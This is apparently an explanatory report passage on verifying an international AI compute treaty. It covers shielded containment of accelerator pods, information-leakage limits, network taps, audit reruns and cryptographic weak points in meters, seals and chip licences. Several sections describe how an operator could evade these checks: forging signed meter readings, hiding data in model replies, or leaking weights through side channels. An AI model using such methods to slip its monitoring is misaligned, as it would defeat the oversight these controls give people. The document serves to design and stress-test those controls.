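Once inspectors have found a building full of accelerators, they could contain it by controlling everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors would then not need to trust any chip, whereas the alternative is to try to make the chips report their own work accurately. A hidden training run is of little use if the operator cannot get the finished model out.

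The main argument for containment is that nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip does only what it is supposed to do. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

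In May 2026 MIRI published a study of how to contain existing data centres. The study is an estimate from a three-week project, and nobody has built the system it describes.

### Perimeters and barriers

The verifier can draw a perimeter around a building, a hall or a single pod. A perimeter around the building stops the operator from communicating with the chips except through monitored cables. Perimeters around pods also stop the pods from working together in secret. Smaller perimeters each enclose less unobserved computing but require more barriers. MIRI's example uses units of eight Nvidia racks, or 576 accelerators.

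Information could leak out as radio waves or light, as sound, as electrical signals in cables and pipes, through hidden optical fibre, or with a person who carries a device in or out. The design has barriers against each:

- A sheet-metal enclosure around the unit and metal plates between racks block radio waves and airborne sound. Cables, air and water pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends.
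- Filters on the power cables remove high-frequency signals.
- Cooling water falls through open air into a plastic tank, which breaks the path for both sound and electricity.
- Equipment that the verifier controls converts optical signals to electrical ones and back, so that only the data gets through and not anything hidden in the light itself.

The last measure is cheap for a unit that only runs inference, because it needs only a handful of converters. A unit taking part in large-scale training would need hundreds, which would cost several percent of the servers' price.

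The verifier also transmits radio noise inside the enclosure to drown out hidden signals, while using antennas to detect them. To keep the noise from masking the signals it is trying to detect, the verifier can pause the noise at moments the operator cannot predict, or subtract it from the recording, since it knows exactly what it transmitted. Ordinary radios have reduced their own noise about 8,000-fold by subtraction.

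### The Shannon-Hartley limit

The barriers do not have to block every signal. The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the most information that any transmitter can send through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N is the power of the noise. The limit holds however clever the transmitter is. For a band 1 gigahertz wide, it works out as follows.

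| Signal ÷ noise | Same ratio in decibels | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +30 | 10 gigabits per second |
| 1 | 0 | 1 gigabit per second |
| 0.001 | −30 | 1.4 megabits per second |
| 0.0000007 | −62 | 1 kilobit per second |

Weakening a strong signal reduces capacity slowly at first. Cutting the signal in the table's top row by a factor of a thousand removes only nine-tenths of the capacity. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, capacity falls almost in proportion to the signal.

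The enclosure reduces the signal power S and the jammer raises the noise power N, so their effects multiply. Suppose the strongest signal the operator can send without the sensors detecting it is as powerful as the natural noise. If the enclosure weakens it 10,000-fold and the jammer makes the noise 160 times stronger, S/N is about 0.0000006 and the capacity is about 900 bits per second. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten billion-fold. An enclosure for AI racks would weaken them less because it needs openings for air, power and cables.

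The theorem is certain, but applying it depends on uncertain inputs. The verifier has to know how strong a signal could be without its sensors detecting it, apply the theorem's limit to every possible channel, and add up the results. MIRI believes the list of channels is complete, but it calls this a strong claim and asks readers to try to refute it.

The amount of data a power cable could carry depends heavily on the noise. Commercial filters have to let the mains current through, and they typically also pass frequencies of several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that a signal 100 times stronger than the noise in a 10-kilohertz band could carry about 67 kilobits per second on one cable, or 4.3 megabits per second across a unit's 64 cables. MIRI expects added noise to cut the rate on each cable to tens of bits per second, but Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration among the open problems.

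### What a few kilobits per second allows

MIRI aims to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model (70 gigabytes at one byte per weight) would take more than three years. The LoRA update for DeepSeek-R1 that takes 22 minutes to transfer at a 1 MB/s bandwidth cap would take 25 days at 5 kilobits per second, which is 1,600 times slower.

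The target applies to each perimeter, however, and a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 174 perimeters, each enclosing 576 accelerators. If every unit held the same 70 GB model and leaked a different part of it, the whole model could get out in about a week. The verifier therefore also needs a limit on total leakage from the building.

Text takes up much less data than model weights. At two bytes per token, a leak of 5 kilobits per second carries about 310 tokens per second, or 27 million a day. That is a tiny fraction of what one unit can produce, but an operator could have a model reason at length inside the perimeter and send out only its conclusions. Containment is therefore better at stopping hidden training across pods than hidden use of a model already inside.

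Wiping the chips' memory would help a verifier check that no machine is secretly keeping a model. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. A machine that had kept a model would not have room for all the random data, so it would fail to return some of the requested parts unless it could fetch them from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its drives would take hours.

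### Guards, inspections and cost

The operator owns the building, so the barriers need protection from tampering too. MIRI assumes guards, cameras and unannounced inspections, with seals as an extra layer. Inspectors could test an enclosure quickly by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. They could also open some servers, X-ray components and compare the images with those of a known-good part, or take a few machines away and dismantle them completely.

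MIRI is unsure whether even complete dismantling would give inspectors the advantage over a state that had hidden something during manufacture. It expects the possibility of dismantling to deter cheating, because the operator would not know what the inspectors could find.

The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the unit's eight racks, which cost $4 million each. Most of this would go on power filters and perhaps jamming electronics. The range is wide because manufacturers currently make the filters largely by hand and to order.

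The parts for all 174 units would cost $6 million to $26 million. This excludes guards and inspections, which could easily cost more, since dismantling ten racks would destroy up to $40 million of hardware. Ten racks are also a small sample. If 1% of the racks contained hidden equipment and dismantling always revealed it, inspectors would have only about a 10% chance of finding any. If 10% of the racks contained it, the chance would be 65%.

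### Network taps

Containment forces traffic onto known cables, but the verifier still has to find out what the traffic contains. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The simplest kind uses two glass fibres fused together to send part of the light to a second receiver, and an inspector can check the joint with a microscope. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it. This adds a short delay but lets the tap remove messages hidden in the timing of the data or in the addressing information around it.

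A tap reads the content of traffic rather than only counting bytes as a bandwidth limiter does, so the verifier can rerun the declared work and check whether it produces the same traffic. To protect the operator's secrets, the tap would send out only hashes, and the operator would keep the original data for later checks.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps at different points.

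| Position of the tap | What it reads | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, replies and operators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, and weights loaded or saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Samples of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

Taps at the edge are cheap because text takes little bandwidth. For a unit of 256 accelerators producing 385,000 tokens per second, Cankaya allows 250 bytes per token, since commercial services send each token with a long label. That comes to 96 MB/s, almost 100 times a 1 MB/s cap unless the operator adds the labels outside the pod. For 200,000 accelerators, he allows for 100 times this traffic and estimates that the equipment would cost $885,000.

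Stock exchanges already use similar devices. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them to copy and timestamp its network traffic for regulators. But an exchange controls the rooms where its taps sit, while a treaty verifier would have to protect taps in a rival's building.

Optical taps also miss traffic that stays inside a rack with copper links, such as Nvidia's NVL72. Tapping copper would require help from the makers of switches or signal boosters, and production could not start for at least a year. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a large training run could take place entirely within one pod, sending no traffic through taps between pods. The verifier would then depend on the storage and edge taps to detect training data entering or the finished model leaving.

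### The combined low-trust design

Cankaya's working paper on low-trust verification combines containment, taps and re-execution. The check has five steps.

1. A tap records everything that passes between a contained pod and the outside.
2. The operator keeps the original data and describes what each part of it was, for example a reply to a customer.
3. The verifier later picks random parts of the record to check.
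4. The operator feeds the originals into an audit room inside the data centre. Three separate computers there, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, rerun the work and check it against the rules.
5. The computers compare their conclusions. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and both sides receive a copy of exactly what leaves.

No single computer has to be trusted by everyone. The audit room can use fast accelerators that nobody trusts, because a small, simple computer gives them the inputs of a calculation but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so a rigged accelerator could not simply copy it.

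Re-execution may not reproduce the original output exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of requests the chip handles at once. Cankaya argues that the operator can make an exact match possible by logging the number of simultaneous requests along with details of its hardware and software.

The audit room needs much stricter containment than the pods. It holds the verifier's own programmable computers, which handle the operator's weights and customers' data, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. It might occupy only three racks, though, so heavy guarding would be affordable.

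### The draft treaty's monitoring rules

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would provide the legal access that such a design needs. Each state would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. States would register the type, number, location and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

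States would accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites. The draft lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. It also allows limits on the bandwidth between chips. It does not prescribe shielded enclosures or taps, but the technical body that chooses the methods could add them. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

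A state would have to admit inspectors to suspected hidden sites within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year. The demand would need consensus in an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which weakens the check where the two countries would most want it.

### Objections on cost, intrusion and readiness

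The designers raise many of the objections themselves. Cankaya wrote the MIRI containment study as well as the papers on taps and the combined design, and members of the same MIRI team wrote the treaty, so these documents are not independent evidence for one another. Baker and colleagues' doubts about the network layer also apply to taps.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The estimated cost of parts fits that goal, but the cost of labour may not. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes five or six people, each working 1,600 hours a year. The treaty proposal cites US nuclear power plants as a precedent for continuous monitoring, but the regulator stations only two resident inspectors at each plant, far fewer than containment would need.

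The treaty proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry, but it treats the risks of unrestricted AI development as worse. To make the rules easier to accept, it would allow less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Containment depends on guards and on inspectors who can open machines, so it would be weakest at the sites where a state has the most reason to hide something.

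Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months using existing components. He leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power the audit room without creating a leak, and what an alarm should do if the computers disagree. He considers fixed circuits safer than reprogrammable equipment, but nobody has built a tap that removes hidden messages using fixed circuits alone. He and MIRI call for outsiders to build and attack prototypes before anyone relies on the design.

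## Where physical measures depend on cryptography

Most physical measures use cryptography somewhere. Cankaya's combined design surrounds the accelerators with metal and guards, but its central record is a list of hashes. A current sensor or a loop of optical fibre works without cryptography, but its output often reaches the verifier through a building and a network that the operator controls, so designers usually protect the output in transit with a signature.

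### Following a measurement to the verdict

An analyst can find where a measure depends on public keys by following one measurement from the event to the verifier's judgement. At each step, the analyst asks what would go wrong if the operator could forge every public-key signature.

1. A device responds to the event, as a coil responds to a change in current. A forged signature cannot alter this step.
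2. A circuit or program turns the response into a record. If the device accepts any program with a valid signature, a forger can replace the program.
3. The record waits in the device or in a store nearby. If only a signature shows that it is the original, a forger can rewrite it.
4. The record travels to the verifier. If only a signature ties it to the device, a forger can send a different one.
5. The verifier compares the record with a reference, such as a declaration or an earlier photograph. A forger can change the reference too if only a signature protects it.

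The table applies the test to five measures. Each has a version that fails and at least one that does not.

| Measure | Depends on public-key signatures | Needs only hashes or shared keys | Needs no cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Meter signs its readings and sends them over the operator's network | Meter tags its readings with a key that the verifier loaded by hand | Inspector reads the meter on site |
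| Bandwidth limiter | Signed firmware sets the limit | Inspectors copy out the firmware and compare its hash with the approved one | Inspectors check a physical speed switch |
| Electronic seal | Seal signs its status messages | Seal tags its messages with a shared key | Inspector compares a fibre-optic or glitter seal with a photograph |
| Camera | Camera signs its video | Camera tags its video with a shared key | Inspector collects recordings from a sealed recorder |
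| Network tap | Tap signs hashes and sends them over the operator's network | Tap sends hashes over a guarded cable | Both sides guard a full copy of the traffic |

The columns further to the right require more labour and usually delay the result. The last column also assumes that nobody can update the device's software remotely, because a sealed recorder that accepts such updates would fail at the second step.

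### One meter read remotely, another by an inspector

An operator has agreed to keep the accelerators in one hall switched off. The verifier allows 10 kilowatts for lights and cameras, or 7,200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a 30-day month. The operator secretly runs 1,000 H100s, which draw about a kilowatt each with their servers, so the hall draws about 1,010 kilowatts and uses about 727,200 kWh over the month.

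The first meter sends a reading every second through the operator's network and signs each one with ECDSA. Its sensor correctly registers 1,010 kilowatts. The operator uses a quantum computer to calculate the meter's secret key from its public key, then replaces the genuine readings with false ones of about 10 kilowatts. The signatures are valid and the readings are within the allowance, so the verifier finds nothing wrong. Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings when they calculate how much computing an operator could hide. For this meter, that assumption depends entirely on the signature.

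A stronger box around the meter would not help, because the operator calculates the secret key elsewhere and never has to open the box. Seals and tamper sensors protect only the copy of the key stored inside.

The second meter has no network connection, only a counter in a sealed housing that adds up the energy used. Once a month an inspector checks the seal, writes down the total and subtracts the previous month's figure, recorded in the inspector's own notebook. The difference is 727,200 kWh, about a hundred times the allowance. The operator could still evade the meter, but only by physical means, such as running a cable around it or defeating the seal.

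The disadvantage is the delay between readings. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size at which the draft superintelligence treaty would ban a training run. Weekly visits would cut this to about a quarter. If two inspectors spent a day on each visit, monthly visits would take 24 person-days a year for this hall and weekly visits 104, about half of a full-time job. A running total also doesn't show how the power draw varies over time, so a verifier looking for training would need a sealed recorder as well.

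Another meter tags its readings with a key it shares with the verifier. The verifier learns of a violation within seconds, and a quantum computer would not help the operator forge the tags. But the tags prove nothing to other states, because the verifier has the same key and could have forged them. One remedy is to keep the sealed counter as well, and have an inspector and a representative of the operator read it together and initial a paper record.

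Tags of this kind are still secure only if nobody finds a mathematical shortcut to forging them. The verifier can remove this condition by filling a memory card with secret random numbers before installation and keeping a copy. The meter then tags each reading using one fixed secret and 16 bytes from the card that it never reuses, so a forger without these secrets can only guess. At one reading a second, a year's supply takes up about 500 MB. A plain one-time pad, which combines random numbers with the message, would hide the readings but would not stop somebody from altering them.

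### Signed data from nuclear seals and cameras

Nuclear safeguards equipment has moved from shared keys towards public keys. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of an electronic seal from Sandia National Laboratories. The seal monitors a loop of optical fibre around a container and sends a message to the inspectorate if somebody breaks the loop. The message passes through the operator's building, and the designers treat the operator as an adversary.

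| Generation | How the seal authenticates its messages | How it gets its encryption key | Effect of a public-key break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared key | Inspectorate loads it by hand | None |
| 2 | Signature with a key pair that the seal generates | Inspectorate loads it by hand | Signatures fail, but the encryption key is still secret |
| 3 | The same, with the seal's public key certified by the inspectorate | Inspectorate loads it by hand | Same as generation 2 |
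| 4 | Same as generation 3 | Both ends agree on it over the network, using temporary public keys | Signatures and encryption both fail |

Sandia had practical reasons for each change. A first-generation seal needs two keys of its own, and the inspectorate has to track them, load them onto the right device and protect the copies it holds. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. If all of them were electronic and used two keys each, the 46,000 keys would fit into about 1.5 MB but would be difficult to keep secret for years while staff install and replace seals around the world.

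In later generations, the seal generates its own signing key and never reveals the secret half. If the seal detects an attempt to open it, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key that the inspectorate can recognise. As with the power meter, this does not protect against someone who calculates the secret key without touching the device.

The first generation had two advantages that matter again now. Shared-key calculations use little power, which suits a battery that has to last several years. They also run on simpler electronics, which are easier to take apart and check for hidden features. An AI verifier that distrusts the manufacturer would value this easier inspection even if public-key cryptography were safe.

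Sandia wanted its camera, motion detector and door switch to also support the fourth generation by the end of 2016. The IAEA's current surveillance cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection, tamper-indicating housings and an actively protected core that holds the secrets. The agency's public description does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it which layers would survive a break in public-key cryptography. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras. It receives some data in real time, and inspectors review other recordings on site.

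The IAEA's new passive seal has no batteries or electronics, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it has no key that anyone could calculate, but an inspector has to visit it. Inspectors can query the agency's electronic optical sealing system remotely, according to the IAEA, and that system works together with video cameras.

The safeguards community has discussed the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption since at least 2018, when a five-minute talk at the IAEA's safeguards symposium, *Quantum Computers and Preparing Future-Proof Encryption* (2018), covered how organisations could start to protect their systems. Researchers at Argonne and Sandia then reviewed every data-security requirement that the IAEA had published to assess whether quantum computers could break the encryption it prescribes. *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards*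 (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study, which includes near-term recommendations for protecting past, current and future data. The IAEA does not appear to have published a timetable for moving its seals and cameras to post-quantum signatures.

Commercial security cameras depend on cryptography in a similar way. Under ONVIF's *MediaSigning Spec v2606*, an industry standard, a camera hashes all the video frames recorded since it last signed, then signs the hashes. A certificate connects the camera's public key to its owner. If the public-key cryptography were broken, the hashes would still match only the original video, but the signature would no longer show that they came from the camera. A verifier could therefore keep most of the scheme and change only how it gets the hashes, for example by having an inspector collect them.

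Household smart meters are the nearest mass-market equivalent of a remote power meter. DLMS/COSEM, an international standard for them, offers a basic level of security that uses only shared keys and higher levels that add elliptic-curve signatures. A verifier could use only shared keys and make them longer, but it would then have to load a key into every meter by hand. This is easy with one meter per building but takes much more work with one for each of the 1,400 racks at a large site.

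### Signatures that control the chip

In the examples so far, a forged signature hides a violation. On a chip, it can remove the limit itself.

Firmware limits usually depend on two protections described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of the flexHEG enclosure. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. Rollback protection rejects version numbers below a stored value, so the owner cannot reinstall an older version with a known flaw. An operator who could forge the manufacturer's signature could defeat both by signing firmware without the bandwidth limit and giving it a higher version number.

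Links disconnected at the factory avoid this dependency on cryptography. Inspectors could also install firmware by hand, with remote updates disabled. At five minutes per accelerator, one update at a site with 100,000 accelerators would take about 8,300 hours, or five people working for a year. Enforcing the limit in a few hundred network devices instead of the accelerators would reduce this to a few days.

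The licence design that Ansari describes has variants that depend on different things. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), each of the thousands of small circuits on the chip generates a random number, and a licence works only for that number, so the operator cannot reuse an old licence. The main version checks an ECDSA signature. It needs about 40,000 transistors per circuit, and 10,000 circuits would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100.

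The main version has the advantage that the chip stores no secret. Its public key is useless to somebody who scans the chip under a microscope, unless that person also has a quantum computer. Petrie names this risk and proposes two variants that would withstand it:

- A shared-key variant stores a 256-bit secret in each circuit and uses the AES-256 cipher. The operator could try to extract the secret physically, so every circuit should have a different one.
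- A variant without any cipher stores 10,000 secret bits in each circuit, and the regulator keeps a copy. The circuit asks for 50 randomly chosen bits, and a licence is valid if it contains them.

The second variant works much like a one-time pad, except that it gradually becomes less secure as the operator sees more of its bits. Monthly licences, plus some for restarts, would come to about 100 over five years, by which time the operator would have seen at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. It would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which leaves 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying them all would take about a year, for a single month's licence.

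The regulator would have more secrets to protect. With 10,000 such circuits, each chip has 12.5 MB of secrets, and a million chips have 12.5 terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, but a thief who copied it could license every chip.

A chip can contain circuits that use different cryptographic algorithms, and an operator would have to get past nearly all of them because each can halt essential logic. If half used ECDSA and the other half AES-256, breaking ECDSA alone would leave the chip unusable. This protection is inexpensive, but it has to be built in before the chip leaves the factory.

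Encrypted links that determine which chips belong to a pod have the same weakness. If a chip proves its membership with a certificate from the manufacturer, an operator who can forge certificates can add more chips. The manufacturer could instead load one shared key into every chip in a pod. This is simple to manage, but extracting the key from any chip compromises the whole pod. Giving each pair of chips its own key limits the damage but requires 2,556 keys for a pod of 72 chips. With either scheme, a trusted party has to load keys into every replacement chip. Closed wiring inside a sealed enclosure needs no membership keys, but repairs require breaking the seal.

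### Hashed records of network traffic

Checking which model ran is the hardest goal to meet without cryptography, because the verifier needs evidence about the data themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes SHA-256 hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a dedicated fibre. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of what the device sends, so the operator can confirm that it sends nothing else.

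The hashes let the verifier check a declaration later and prevent the operator from inventing a different history afterwards. In one of their examples, each hash covers 150 network messages of one token each. The first prompt produces a reply of 120 tokens and the second a reply of 70, so the first hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. Months later, the verifier picks this hash at random and asks the operator to account for it. The operator brings both prompts and replies to a secure facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 messages and hashes them. If the new hash matches, the operator has shown that the declared work produces exactly the traffic that left the building that day.

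Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of traffic per token. The operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes (PB) of data a year. The drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. With one hash per message, the verifier would receive 200 PB of hashes a year.

Hashing 150 messages at a time would reduce the stored data to about 1.3 PB, which fits on 48 drives of 28 TB each. An inspector could carry away one drive a week, so the check would not need a network connection out of the country. The drive would have to stay in a sealed housing until the inspector arrived, since the operator could otherwise replace the hashes.

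A strictly physical version would have to keep the traffic itself under joint guard, because without hashes the verifier could not otherwise know that the operator's copy was unchanged. Storing the 1,260 PB would take 45,000 drives a year. Storing only the tokens, at two bytes each, would take about 450, but the tap would then have to interpret the traffic instead of just copying it. Cankaya wants the tap to be as simple as possible because a simple device is easier to check and harder to attack.

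The link between the tap and the verifier is the remaining weak point. Cankaya notes that guards or sensors would have to protect it, and considers placing the verifier's receiving equipment in or near the data centre. The tap could also sign a summary hash of a long list of earlier hashes, which would reveal whether the operator had dropped any of them. If public-key cryptography were broken, the signature would be worthless, but an inspector could still read the current summary from a display on the tap and compare it with the one the verifier had calculated from the hashes it received. The summary is 32 bytes long, or 64 characters on paper, and any missing or altered hash would change it.

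If each hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier can read the operator's replies without a quantum computer by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens and comparing the results. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing 100 messages together.

The operator can also hide information in declared replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the verifier tolerates small rounding differences in reruns, the operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would remove most of this hidden capacity. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* bases a whole check on the same idea, that the better a permitted calculation predicts the output, the less room the output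 has for the results of undeclared work.

That proposal has three ways to rerun the work without exposing secrets. Two use guarded enclosures, and the third uses zero-knowledge proofs. Some common proof systems rely on elliptic curves, so an operator with a quantum computer could forge proofs of false statements. Others rely only on hashes and would resist this attack.

None of this has been tested at full scale. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their device handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 320 gigabits per second their example data centre would send. They note that commercial network equipment already handles such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

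### Better signatures or physical layers

If post-quantum signatures work, a verifier may not need strictly physical designs. It could keep its remote meters, seals and cameras and replace only the signature scheme inside them. This would avoid most of the travel and delay that strictly physical designs require, and the verifier could still prove to third states where a reading came from. The change would also be easier for an AI treaty than for banks or telephone networks, because the treaty's verifier could order new monitoring devices with post-quantum signatures built in.

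Signature size is manageable for a meter with mains power. Signing a reading every second with the smallest version of ML-DSA would produce 209 MB of signatures a day, but signing once a minute would cut this to 3.5 MB. Where signatures are too slow or too large, devices can still use shared keys. A table in the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* lists RSA-2048 and 256-bit elliptic-curve keys as having zero bits of strength against a quantum computer, while AES-256, a shared-key cipher, keeps an ample 128 bits.

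Physical measures are not necessarily safer than cryptographic ones. The Los Alamos team defeated every seal it tested, while forging an ML-DSA signature would require a mathematical breakthrough. Inspectors can also make mistakes or take bribes.

Supporters of physical layers can still object that a sound algorithm does not make a sound system. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Assuring privacy and confidentiality in a quantum enabled future* (2025) makes this point about post-quantum cryptography in general. The second generation of Sandia's seal is an example. The seal sent its public key over the operator's network when it first connected, so an operator who also obtained the encryption key could substitute its own public key and sign whatever it liked, without breaking the seal's signatures. Post-quantum signatures would not have fixed this flaw.

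Upgrading to quantum-safe algorithms is also slow. CSIRO's *Quantum safe transition report* warns that organisations cannot simply swap in the new algorithms, which produce longer encrypted messages. *Post Quantum Cryptography in IoT Ecosystem* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, expects difficulties for connected devices with little bandwidth, processing power or storage, a description that fits a battery-powered seal. Accelerators with a public key fixed in their circuits cannot switch, so a verifier would need physical checks for as long as those chips stay in use.

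Even a successful encryption upgrade does not protect data that somebody has already copied. A rival state could store encrypted camera images or supply-current recordings now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer. Operators therefore have their own reason to prefer designs that keep the raw data inside the building.

The better argument for keeping a physical layer is that forgery with a broken key leaves no trace in the record, so the verifier has no reason to investigate. The verifier needs at least one check that does not depend on the same key, but this check does not have to cover every meter. Suppose that a site has 1,400 rack meters with post-quantum signatures, each with a sealed counter that its software cannot change. If inspectors read 50 random counters a month and compare them with the transmitted totals, they have about a 92% chance of catching an operator that has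 falsified the readings of 5% of the meters. At five minutes per counter, this takes about four hours. If the operator has falsified only 1% of them, the chance is about 40% in a single month and nearly 80% over three months if the falsification continues.
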